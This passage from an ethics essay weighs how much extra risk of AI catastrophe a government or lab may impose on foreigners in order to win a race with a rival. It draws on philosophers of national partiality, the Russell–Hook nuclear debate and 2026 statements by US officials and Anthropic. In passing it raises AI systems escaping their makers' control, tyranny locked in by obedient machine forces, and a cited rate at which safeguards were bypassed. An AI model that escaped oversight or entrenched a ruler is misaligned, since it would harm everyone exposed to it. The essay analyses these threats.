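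Unequal probabilities can outweigh even a very large *w*. With the original figures, an impartial government should prefer the risk from its own project only if that disaster were less than about 71% as likely as the rival's. A government that cared only about its citizens could accept a disaster from its own project being up to five times as likely as the rival's, because it would kill a fifth as many citizens.

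A weight of 2.5 treats the lives of two citizens as equal to those of five foreigners. According to McMahan, most people believe that a parent who cannot save everyone may save their own child rather than two children who are strangers. McMahan also thinks that compatriots have a weaker claim to partiality than family members have. These views don't rule out 2.5, since a parent might be entitled to save their child rather than three or four others, but they suggest that a government using that weight would be claiming a lot of partiality. The parent's case also concerns only rescue, whereas a government that builds a dangerous system is itself putting people at risk.

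### Giving, rescuing and harming

McMahan thinks partiality has the most scope when people are giving benefits. A mother may buy her son an expensive present even if spending the money on toys for poorer children would do more good. Partiality has less scope when people are preventing harm, as in the choice between saving one's own child and saving two strangers. It has the least scope when they are causing harm, especially as a means to some good. A father whose two children need organ transplants may not kill another child to get the organs. McMahan expects partiality toward compatriots to be even more restricted.

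Miller, who believes in duties to compatriots, draws a similar line with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill a compatriot, and someone could switch it to a track where it would kill a foreigner instead. Miller thinks switching it would be wrong, and that morality at this level requires "strict impartiality at least as far as nationality is concerned".

So far the government in the uneven disaster has only had a preference. The extra weight it gave its citizens was acceptable there, but may not be acceptable in a decision to build. If the government builds its own system so that the rival's will not come first, it exposes 200 million foreigners to a danger it created in order to protect people from one created by someone else. If Miller is right, it must count citizens and foreigners equally when it does this, so *w* is 1 and its own project is the worse one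 by 210 to 150.

A defender of the government could reply that the foreigners' deaths would be an unintended side effect, unlike killing them for their organs. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks partiality has some force in such cases. In his example, a father can save his daughter from an attacker only by throwing a grenade that will also kill innocent bystanders. Hurka thinks the father may throw it even if it kills more than one bystander. A nation at war may likewise give some preference to its own civilians over the enemy civilians it kills as a side effect.

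Another philosopher, David Lefkowitz, objects to comparing compatriots to daughters. He argues that it would be wrong to throw a grenade to save a compatriot, knowing that it would kill one or several foreigners, and he sees no reason why war should make a difference. He seems right about the grenade, but whether the same holds for governments depends on whether nationality matters equally in every setting.

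### Where nationality counts

Davis, in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, argues that partiality toward compatriots does not extend to war. Some relationships give people reasons to favour each other only in certain contexts. A trade unionist should stand by a fellow member in collective bargaining but has no special reason to help the same person refinance a mortgage. Davis thinks concern for compatriots is limited in this way, unlike a parent's concern for a child.

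In one of Davis's cases, a plane crashes on a remote island, and a survivor has to share out scarce supplies among passengers of many nationalities. The survivor has no special reason to favour a compatriot, but would have a reason to favour a sibling. A naval ship then arrives with room for only some of the survivors. Many people would allow its crew to take passengers from its own country first, but would not allow a fishing boat's crew to do the same, even if they all came from that country. The navy is an institution that the country's citizens share and support, and Davis thinks this makes their nationality relevant.

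Outsiders can also make nationality matter. In another case, terrorists attack a beach resort because its guests come from a particular country. Davis thinks this gives the victims a reason to favour one another when they share out aid, which they would not have if the attackers had chosen the resort at random. War involves both shared institutions and hostile targeting, so Lefkowitz's example cannot show that nationality is irrelevant in war.

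A malfunctioning AI system that kills people regardless of nationality resembles the plane crash. But a government deciding what to do about such a system is like the naval crew, because its citizens pay for the institutions it acts through. Davis's argument therefore gives a government some reason to put its citizens first when it hardens hospitals or stockpiles medicine against an AI disaster, although it would not give a private individual the same reason.

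It is much less clear that the argument supports imposing the danger. Davis considers a case in which someone threatens to remove Bob's life-saving medical device, and a compatriot can stop this only with a grenade that will also kill two foreign bystanders. Throwing the grenade seems wrong, but Davis's view appears to imply that it could be permissible if a national health service had supplied the device. A critic could object that this difference is far too small to make the killing permissible. Davis defends the distinction but adds that war changes the context much more than who paid for a device does. More importantly, Davis grants that even if nationality is relevant in war, it may not be strong enough to justify serious harm to outsiders. So the argument may explain when *w* can rise above 1, but it doesn't show that *w* can reach 2.5.

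### Countries that have no say

About 6.4 billion people, nearly four fifths of humanity, live outside the United States and China. They would die in an extinction caused by either country, but they cannot vote for its government or shut down its AI projects.

International law already gives foreigners some protection against dangers of this kind. Goodin lists several ways in which a state must treat foreigners better than its own citizens. It may divert a river wholly within its borders, even if this harms its citizens downstream, but not one that flows into another country. It may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' property, but not property across the border. American law capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators at $560 million, but if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had suffered a partial meltdown and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised the cap for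 the damage to Canadians.

This pattern makes sense because citizens share in the electricity and can vote out a government that sets the cap too low, whereas Canadians would get the fallout without the electricity or the vote. The same reasoning applies more strongly to an AI project that could kill everyone. A government might claim that its own citizens had accepted the risk through elections, though the claim would be weak if nobody had campaigned on it. It could not claim this about people in Kenya or Peru, who have no vote in its elections.

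Beaton and colleagues draw similar limits from the Covid-19 pandemic. They argue that a government may not favour its citizens by violating other people's human rights or making existing deprivation worse, and they doubt that it may do so by relying on unfair advantages over other countries. They also distinguish failing to help other countries from depriving them. The United States deprived them when it tried to secure the available supply of the antiviral drug remdesivir, because this blocked other countries from getting the drug at all.

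Miller is more permissive about vaccines. In a hypothetical flu pandemic with too few doses, Miller thinks a government may vaccinate its vulnerable citizens before sending any doses abroad, even if some foreigners are more vulnerable. Beaton and colleagues accept that hard conflicts of this sort can arise, provided the government acts in good faith and makes up for its partiality elsewhere, for example by waiving patents or sending economic aid.

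This permission applies poorly to an AI project. A government that keeps a vaccine for its own citizens leaves foreigners exposed to a virus it did not make, while a government that builds a dangerous AI system creates the danger. The government building the system could offer other countries a share of the profits, access to safety tests or a vote on whether to proceed. The vote would be a real concession. A share of the profits would benefit other countries if the project went well, but it could not compensate any of their citizens killed in a catastrophe.

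Some arguments for favouring compatriots also weaken here, or support outsiders instead. Vernon bases special concern on the distinctive risks that citizens impose on each other, and concedes in a footnote that the argument would fail if political societies stopped being distinctive in these ways. If an AI system could kill everyone, the American government's political choices about it endanger Peruvians about as much as Americans. On Vernon's reasoning, both should have similar claims to protection from that danger, though Americans remain more exposed to their own police. Goodin's division of labour has a similar result. Peru's government can vaccinate Peruvians but can do very little to protect them from a laboratory in California or Beijing. If responsibility should go to whoever can discharge it, the governments that control the laboratories are responsible for Peruvians as well.

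Vernon also says that a group may give its members special advantages only if outsiders are free to do the same for themselves. Miller objects that Vernon turns this condition, the Iteration Proviso, into a demand for global equality of opportunity. Miller starts from a milder reading, which rules out acts such as invading other countries or dumping nuclear waste on them. Even that reading seems to count against a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone in other countries.

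The government could answer that its project protects these countries too, since someone has to build the technology first and a poor country might suffer more if the rival won. This is a serious reply, because people do not normally need everyone's consent to impose risks that leave everyone better off. Miller makes a similar point about road traffic, which most of us accept for its benefits although it endangers us all, but adds that special duties could arise towards people whom the traffic system unavoidably left worse off overall.

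Whether an AI project is a net burden on a third country, such as Indonesia, depends partly on how its risk compares with that of its rival. If the government's own project has a 6% risk of catastrophe and the rival's has 10%, finishing first lowers the risk to Indonesians by four percentage points. That would not excuse imposing the 6% risk if both projects could have stopped.

If both countries' risks of causing extinction are 10%, finishing first doesn't protect Indonesians from extinction, because it only replaces one country's risk with the other's. It could protect them only if everyone survives and Indonesians then live better than they would have if the other side had won. They may, but special obligations to American or Chinese citizens are no evidence of that, and Indonesians are better placed than either government to say which victory they would prefer.

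## The argument that whose values prevail matters more than who causes harm

A government that cannot appeal to its citizens' safety can still appeal to the world they would live in afterwards. If everyone survives the arrival of superintelligence, somebody's values may shape the future, and people care a great deal about whose. The argument runs as follows:

1. If AI kills everyone, it makes no difference who built it.
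2. If everyone survives, life will be better under our values than under our rival's.
3. Our project and our rival's are equally likely to kill everyone.
4. It is therefore better for our project to finish first.

This argument ranks the outcomes in which people survive, not the catastrophes. Suppose two ferries are equally likely to sink, one bound for Dublin and the other for Liverpool. A passenger who wants to be in Dublin should take the Dublin ferry, but she needn't think that drowning on the way there is any better than drowning on the way to Liverpool. Likewise, an American who accepts the argument prefers the American gamble only because of what happens if it goes well.

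### How much extra risk the argument allows

A passenger who badly wanted to reach Dublin might board the Dublin ferry even if it were somewhat likelier to sink. The argument about values also extends to unequal risks, and a short calculation shows how far. Score a safe victory for one's own side as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. A safe victory for the rival scores 1 − *g*, where *g* is the *value gap*. The gap is 0 if the rival's victory would be just as good as one's own, and 1 if it would be as bad as catastrophe. The expected scores are:

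- own project first: 1 − *p*
- rival project first: (1 − *q*)(1 − *g*)

One's own project does at least as well as the rival's when *p* is no greater than *q* + *g*(1 − *q*). If the rival's risk *q* is 10%, a gap *g* of 0.05 allows one's own risk *p* to be as high as 14.5%, and a gap of 0.5 allows 55%.

| Value gap (*g*) | Highest own risk if rival's is 1% | If rival's is 10% | If rival's is 50% |
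|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 10.9% | 50.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 14.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.2 | 20.8% | 28% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 55% | 75% |

A party can find its own value gap by estimating the highest risk of extinction it would accept to turn a safe rival victory into a safe victory of its own. If that risk is 5%, its gap is 0.05. Even with a gap this small, a government whose rival had a 10% risk of causing extinction would be willing to raise everyone's chance of dying by up to 4.5 percentage points. For 8.2 billion people, an increase of 4.5 points means about 370 million deaths on average.

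The gap matters most when the rival's project is fairly safe. If the rival's risk is 1%, a gap of 0.05 raises the risk a government can accept from its own project to nearly 6%, but if the rival's risk is 50%, the same gap raises it only to 52.5%. Whose values prevail matters only if people survive, so someone who expects the rival's AI to kill everyone has little reason to worry about the rival's values.

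The value gap, *g*, equals *W*/(1 + *C*), where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the loss from catastrophe in the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues. If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1, and the gap is about 0.09 when *C* is 10 and about 0.01 when *C* is 100. The gap is therefore large only if losing to the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction, which depends on what life under the rival would be like. The formula also assumes that the winner's values would prevail, which is doubtful.

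The calculation so far leaves out who causes the harm. If a lab counts an extinction it caused as *k* times as great a loss as one caused by somebody else, the highest risk it should accept is the figure in the table divided by *k*. With a rival risk of 10% and a gap of 0.05, a *k* above 1.45 would make the lab prefer that its rival go first, even at equal risk. With a gap of 0.5, *k* would have to exceed 5.5. Someone who says that whose values prevail matters more than who causes harm is in effect claiming that *k* falls below these limits. That is easy to believe when the gap is large, but an ordinary reluctance to kill people could outweigh a small gap.

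### What American officials and companies have said

The most sweeping statements come from the American government. According to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", ranking it above safety and job losses. In September he added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, takes the remarks as a sign that Washington worries China may be catching up.

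Taken literally, "nothing else would matter" means that the value gap is 1 and that the United States should therefore accept any risk of extinction to stop China from winning. Bessent presumably didn't mean that. "Biggest risk" is ambiguous too, since a risk can be bigger because it is worse or because it is more likely. Someone who thought AI had almost no chance of killing everyone could call a Chinese lead the biggest risk even if their value gap was small.

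President Trump mostly avoids the trade-off. On September 13, 2026, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would help address the technology's risks, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Two weeks later, he likened fears that AI will kill everyone to "hoaxes" and ruled out cooperating with China because the United States was "leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). If the risk from one's own AI is close to zero, one doesn't need to claim better values to justify taking it. "Whoever wins AI wins" doesn't mention values either, and Xi Jinping could say it just as fairly. The two governments still agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid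 AI tensions*.

Technology executives had been making similar claims for years, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that these claims serve the people making them. The article describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, took out the day after attending Trump's inauguration. In it, he told the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

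Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. It contends that the political system where the most advanced AI is first built will shape the rules for its use, and therefore whose interests it serves. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, which has limited how much they could repress. AI could do this work instead. Anthropic cites the facial recognition and biometric data collection already in use in Xinjiang, and says that China has exported such technology to other autocrats. If such regimes lead in AI, the company thinks the outcome is likely to be worse "for those regimes' own citizens or anyone else".

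Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar case in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He warns that declining to build AI may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if those projects avoid disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies".

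These are separate claims. If Chinese projects are careless, *q* is greater than *p*, and the reason to prefer the American project is impartial. Only the claim about domination concerns the value gap. Amodei also combined the two in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, arguing that democracies must stay ahead both because China would use powerful AI badly and because a close race is dangerous in itself.

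Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese projects are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. With a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are worrying, but they mostly concern misuse, so they are weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would escape its makers' control.

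*2028* also doesn't directly compare an American victory with a Chinese one. In its favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models are a few months behind, much as they are now, but China adopts AI faster and sells it more widely. Anthropic also warns that calling the competition a race wrongly implies a finish line. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, likewise thinks a country could win by supplying the models that everyone else builds on, and says that people downloaded China's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Finishing first may therefore determine less about the future than the formula implies.

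### Whether Amodei accepts the formula

Amodei seems to want less risk than the formula allows. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but also that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The formula wouldn't justify stopping then. If both projects had a 90% risk, it would still favour one's own for any gap above zero, because of the 10% of cases in which people survive. Someone who would stop anyway thinks a company should refuse some risks even if its rival takes them.

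Amodei also rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since developers' choices affect the risk. This matters for the formula, which leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the rival's risk is 10%, the value gap is 0.05, and a lab's own risk is 14%. The lab's project passes the test. But if the lab is three months ahead, and two more months of work would cut its risk to 9%, launching now would be indefensible.

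According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A lead of three or four months would allow only a short delay.

### Beijing's reply and other objections

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also reports objections from three Chinese researchers in the state-run *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips. Xiao Qian pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes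 "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

Most of this is about motives. If Anthropic profits from restrictions on its competitors, people should be more sceptical when it calls them dangerous, but the claim could still be true. Beijing also doesn't argue in its reply that the world would be better off under Chinese leadership. In May, according to Seth, a foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together for the "common welfare of the international community". Each side presents its position as good for everyone and suspects the other of wanting to dominate.

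Bauschard, an American critic, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country could be ahead in models and behind in robots, factories or military software, and a lead might disappear with the next release. To dominate other countries with drones, China would also need the minerals, engineers and supply chains to build them. Amodei would have to show that a lead in models could overcome these obstacles, and how long that advantage would last.

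Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that it would remain an obedient tool of the Chinese state. The formula partly resolves this, because the value gap counts only when the rival keeps control, and a person can consistently fear both escape and Chinese control. But the more likely a Chinese system is to escape, the less likely a future under Chinese values is, and the less the value gap adds to the case for racing.

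The formula also leaves out the chance that racing provokes a war. Bauschard cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or attack the American effort before the lead became permanent. If racing did make war more likely, that would count against it, however good the victory might be.

Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from their government's use of AI. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. The essay seems to dismiss the threat too quickly, since a government that represses its own people can also hack other countries or sell surveillance tools abroad, as Anthropic says China does. But the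 essay is right that repression at home and threats to other countries need separate evidence. If the main harm is repression inside China, an American victory helps only if it reduces that repression, and it might not, because China could keep using a slightly worse system at home.

### Better values or merely one's own

Anthropic has described its aims in some terms that are impartial and others that sound partial. *2028* says that it is concerned about risks to humanity from any powerful authoritarian system, and that it doesn't want to harm the interests of the Chinese people. But Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first". A person could hold that view for impartial reasons if they believed that American security is good for everyone.

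McMahan poses a dilemma for people who justify favouring their nation by its admirable qualities. If outsiders don't recognise the qualities as admirable because the standards belong to the national culture, there is reason to doubt that they are, and they are a weak basis for partiality. If the qualities are admirable by standards that hold for anyone, outsiders have the same reason to favour the nation as its own members do, so the reason is no longer partial. McMahan concludes that a nation of unusually admirable people has no stronger case for favouring its own members than any other nation has, although a conspicuously unworthy group may lose whatever case it had.

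The dilemma applies to the values that might shape the future. Suppose free speech and independent courts are better for people than censorship and one-party rule. Then a Chinese citizen has the same reason as an American to want those values to prevail, and if the two countries' projects are equally risky, she should hope that her own country's project loses. Some Germans who opposed Hitler likewise hoped that Germany would lose the war. Americans therefore can't use their nationality as a reason to favor an American project, and the argument would apply equally to a Japanese or German project with the same values.

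An impartial argument must also count the effects on everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that on the scale used here an American victory would be better than a Chinese one by 0.2 for Americans and by 0.02 for people in third countries, but worse by 0.1 for people in China. Averaged over the world's population, the value gap would be only about 0.007. If the Chinese project had a 10% risk of catastrophe, an impartial American government would accept a risk of at most about 10.6% from its own project, while one that counted only the gap for Americans would accept 28%. With different figures the average gap could be much higher, especially if Chinese citizens would also gain from an American victory, but a government that uses only its own citizens' figure is not being impartial.

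A fair estimate of the value gap would compare how each side, including one's own, would be likely to use the technology if it won. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes, Amodei says that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and names AI companies as the next tier of risk, because they control data centres and could influence many millions of users. A constitution or mission statement is limited evidence of how either side would behave.

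The other side of the dilemma concerns values that people favour because they are their own. McMahan suspects that people often admire their national character because their culture taught them to, and because it flatters them. An American official who had grown up in Chengdu might well have found Chinese values just as obviously superior. Learning a belief from one's culture doesn't make it wrong, since people learn arithmetic that way too, but they can check arithmetic without relying on their upbringing. If an official can give thoughtful outsiders no reason they could accept for preferring American values, it is hard to see why those outsiders should face even a slightly higher risk of death for those values.

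### A people's interest in governing itself

People can want to live by their own values without thinking those values are the best. A tenant may want to choose her own wallpaper even if her landlord has better taste, and citizens may want to run their own country even if foreigners would run it slightly better. McMahan, though critical of nationalism, accepts that self-governing nations typically gain a dignity and autonomy that even the most benign outside rule would deny them, because outsiders don't fully share or understand their culture.

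This reply seems to escape the dilemma. It is agent-relative, since it gives Americans a reason to care about who governs America, but it doesn't require them to think highly of themselves. Anyone can understand why self-government matters to people, and Danes and Peruvians have the same reason to care about who governs them. The reply supports partiality toward a lab much less well, because a lab's staff and shareholders are not a people with a claim to govern themselves.

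The reply also supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. Americans' interest in governing themselves gives them a reason to oppose rule by Beijing, but it doesn't justify wanting American values to prevail in other countries. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, democracies set the rules for AI, American AI is "the backbone of the global economy", and Chinese firms sell to few countries outside a small group of autocracies. Indonesians might prefer this to Chinese dominance, but they could still complain that other people had made the rules, just as Americans would complain about rules made in Beijing.

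People in China have the same interest in self-government. A government that doesn't let its citizens choose their leaders can't simply call its rule self-government, so its claim to speak for them is weak. But people who dislike their government may dislike the idea of a foreign one more. If self-government matters for everyone, an impartial observer should prefer whichever winner would leave other peoples freer to run their own affairs. That may well be the United States, but its president's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" gives the rest of the world little assurance of it.

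The interest in self-government is also a poor reason for imposing extra risk on outsiders. Most people think that a country may fight an invader to stay independent, even if a great many people die, but most of those deaths are among its own citizens and the invader's, whereas a dangerous AI project threatens everyone. If a value gap of 0.05 came entirely from Americans' interest in governing themselves, then under the formula the American government would be allowed to add 4.5 percentage points to a Kenyan's risk of death for something only Americans would enjoy. This objection doesn't apply when the two risks are equal, and self-government is then a respectable reason for Americans and people in China to hope that their own side wins.

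## Extinction compared with rule by a rival

People who prefer their own side's project even when it is more dangerous than the rival's need some idea of how bad life under the rival would be compared with everyone dying. We assume for now that the winner's values do shape the future. Rearranging the earlier formula shows that the value gap *g* must be at least (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) to justify the choice. If the rival's project carries a 10% risk of extinction, a government needs a gap of at least 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, to justify a 20% risk from its own. The minimum gap rises to about 0.44 if its own risk is 50%, and 0.89 if it is 90%.

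### What a very large gap implies

A gap can be close to 1 for two different reasons. Life under the rival might be barely worth living, or life after one's own victory might be so good that an ordinary decent life is worth little beside it. If extinction scores 0, a safe rival victory 5 and a safe victory of one's own 100, the gap is 0.95, even though life under the rival might not be miserable for anyone. But someone with this gap would swap a decent life for a gamble with a 95% chance of death and a 5% chance of paradise. Few parents would take that gamble for their children, so few people can have such a gap, even if they greatly look forward to paradise.

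A gap above 1 means that life under the rival would be worse than no life at all. That could be true of a regime that kept most people in permanent torment. But a government that believed the gap was above 1 should prefer its own project even if that project were certain to kill everyone. It should also hope that the rival's project is unsafe, because good safety work by the rival would make the worst outcome more likely. An American official who is glad when Chinese labs take precautions cannot believe the gap is above 1. About 1.4 billion people live under the Chinese government today, and most of them presumably find their lives worth living. The same government might treat people far worse if it had much more powerful AI, but anyone who puts the gap near 1 has to explain why it would.

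### Russell and Hook on nuclear war and communism

People in Western countries made a similar comparison during the Cold War, when those who preferred communist rule to nuclear war said "better red than dead". In 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued about it in *The New Leader*, an American magazine. The Russell Archives' catalogue (2004) dates Hook's opening article, "Foreign Policy for Survival", to April 7. The Archives also list Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats", both from July.

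Some anti-communists quoted the American revolutionary Patrick Henry's demand for liberty or death. Russell (1961) replied in *Has Man a Future?* that Henry's death might have helped other Americans become free, whereas a nuclear war could not make anyone free. It might end the species or leave a few bands of plunderers, and at best it would produce harsh governments that rationed the necessities of life. Even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies said, Russell argued, later generations could improve it, since people had reformed or overthrown many dreadful tyrannies before. He gave the same answer to any Stalinist who would rather end the world than see the other side win.

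Russell had not always put survival first. In October 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, he wrote that he would prefer the chaos of an atomic war to universal domination by a sufficiently evil government. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes his later explanation that his aim had stayed the same, which was to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster. Once the Soviet Union had caught up, preventing such a war required new methods. A war that might kill everyone is far worse than the war he had in mind in 1945, so the same dislike of communist rule justifies less risk of war. His change of position therefore need not mean that he had come to think better of communism.

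Hook thought Russell posed a false choice. Hook (1962) called it absurd to suppose that the West must either fight a nuclear war or surrender, since the balance of terror had so far prevented both and might last until the two sides disarmed under controls. He had argued in his debates with Russell that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself. Hook's objection doesn't show which of the two outcomes would be worse, and neither does the complaint that the test case leaves out a joint pause.

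Hook also complained that people who called nuclear war the greatest of all evils had no right to point out that Khrushchev was milder than Stalin, because they would have given in to Stalin too. The complaint is fair against someone who would accept any regime to avoid the slightest chance of war. But a person can think extinction is worse than rule by Stalin and still accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid Stalin than to avoid Khrushchev. The value gap measures this sort of difference.

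Hook's most important disagreement with Russell was about whether people could ever get rid of a communist world government. Hook doubted it. The existence of countries that were still free or still fighting Hitler had helped resistance movements against him. A communist dictatorship would set up a fake underground in order to destroy the real one. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could order a region to hand over its resistance fighters or be annihilated. Anyone who had favoured disarmament because nobody could survive a nuclear war would then have the same reason to hand over the fighters.

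The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war, which supports Russell's belief that tyrannies end. The collapse is weaker evidence against Hook, who was describing a communist government with no free countries left to oppose it. Soviet citizens, by contrast, could compare their lives with life in the West, and their rulers had to compete with Western armies and economies.

### Kavka on avoiding either disaster

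The philosopher Gregory Kavka agreed that nuclear war would be a graver disaster than Soviet domination, but he argued in 1980 that the United States could permissibly keep its nuclear weapons. He thought nuclear war was less likely if the United States kept them than Soviet domination was if it gave them up. As Seager (1984) notes in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, Kavka set aside the obvious method of multiplying each disaster's badness by its probability because nobody reliably knew the probability of nuclear war.

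Kavka instead proposed a Disaster Avoidance Principle for people who can rank the disasters and their probabilities but can't put figures on them. They should choose the option least likely to end in any disaster. McMahan (1986) objects in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* that Kavka's rankings don't show which option that is. Suppose deterrence carries a 5% chance of war and a 3% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1% chance of war and a 6% chance of domination. War under deterrence is then less likely than domination under disarmament, as Kavka assumed, but the total chance of disaster is 8% with deterrence and 7% with disarmament.

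If a rival's victory counts as a disaster, the principle favours one's own project in the test case even if that project's risk of extinction is 90% and the rival's is 1%. If the rival finishes first, disaster is certain, because everyone either dies or lives under the rival, whereas one's own project might avoid both. Kavka would probably not have accepted this result. He conceded that if the graver disaster is very likely, avoiding disaster altogether is "a rather forlorn hope" and limiting the damage matters more. The result also depends on classing the rival's victory as a disaster. A mildly worse government and a murderous one would both be classed that way, so the principle would recommend the same gamble against either.

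McMahan concedes that it might have been rational to prefer deterrence if disarmament had made Soviet domination almost certain, even though domination was much the lesser evil. The test case is similar, since the rival is sure to win if one's own project doesn't.

McMahan ranks domination as the lesser evil mainly because a nuclear war could prevent future generations from existing. He argues that domination would also be better for people already alive in the United States and allied countries, because a war would probably kill most of them, whereas most would have found life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people in the Soviet bloc did. Some might have preferred to die, but they could hardly appeal to liberty to justify a nuclear war that would also kill people who wanted to live. McMahan also doubts that survivors would be free, since any government that emerged after the war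 would probably be authoritarian.

Many people would risk their own lives to defend their country, but McMahan thinks it doesn't follow that a whole country may run the same risk together. A soldier may be willing to die because other people will live on afterwards, and extinction removes that reason.

### A tyranny that never ends

McMahan assumed, like Russell, that Soviet domination would not last forever. Some people fear that advanced AI could cause lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to remove. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died, soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, or another country intervened. A world government whose police and army were obedient machines would be much less vulnerable to these threats. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, expects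 that even near-future AI could help rulers entrench themselves through automated surveillance and armed drones. The same commenter thinks people have barely examined the further claim that superintelligence would give its owner military power that no one could counter.

How much permanence matters depends on whether future generations count. Suppose humanity would otherwise live in freedom for another 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years. Suppose also that each generation has a value of 1 if it is free and 0.3 if it lives under tyranny.

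| Outcome | Loss to the present generation | Loss over 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | 1,000 |
| Tyranny lasting four generations | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Permanent tyranny | 0.7 | 700 |

For someone who cares only about people alive now, the gap is 0.7 whether the tyranny lasts a century or forever, because none of those people will live to see it end. For someone who also counts future generations, the gap is about 0.003 for a century of tyranny and 0.7 for permanent tyranny. If the rival's project has a 10% risk of extinction, this second person should accept an extinction risk of at most 10.3% from their own project to prevent a century of tyranny, but up to 73% to prevent permanent tyranny.

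Concern for future generations therefore makes both extinction and permanent tyranny much worse, in the same proportion. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* begins from the common argument that the more important AI is, the more important it is for the free world to get it first. That is true, but it also becomes more important that the first system doesn't kill everyone. If both losses are 1,000 times as great, the risk of one worth taking to avoid the other stays the same.

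Nobody knows whether a rival's victory would lead to permanent tyranny, so the extra risk of extinction worth accepting to prevent it depends on how likely that is. With the same figures, if the rival's rule would last either a century or forever and one's own victory would certainly lead to freedom, accepting a 20% risk of extinction over the rival's 10% would require at least a 16% chance that the rival's tyranny would be permanent. If one's own victory also had a 4% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, the required chance for the rival would rise to about 19%. The result also depends heavily on the quality of life under tyranny. If life there were 0.8 as good as life in freedom, the rival's tyranny would have to be about 55% likely to be permanent, even with no such danger from one's own side.

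Someone might object that extinction takes nothing from people who are never born, whereas people born under a tyranny have to live with it. McMahan answers with an idea from Derek Parfit. If the Soviet Union had taken over the world, different couples would have met and had different children, until eventually nobody alive would have existed without the takeover. As long as these people's lives were worth living, the takeover would not have made them worse off. Any reason to spare future generations from domination must therefore be impersonal, and McMahan thinks that from an impersonal point of view, it matters more that future generations exist at all than that they are free from domination.

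This conclusion holds even if the rival's rule is permanent, provided the lives under it are worth living. McMahan, however, holds that once the quality of life has fallen far enough, no number of additional lives can make up for a further fall, although adding lives worth living still has some value. On his view, an enormous population living poorly forever could be better than extinction but still much worse than a free future.

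### Whether other people's values are safe

A person could also expect a large gap without expecting tyranny. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, argues that human value is fragile, so an extremely powerful AI whose goals differed from ours in just one respect might make the future worthless. An AI that cared about happiness but had no notion of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. The general idea is that similar goals lead to similar actions in familiar situations, but to very different actions when someone has the power to pursue those goals to extremes.

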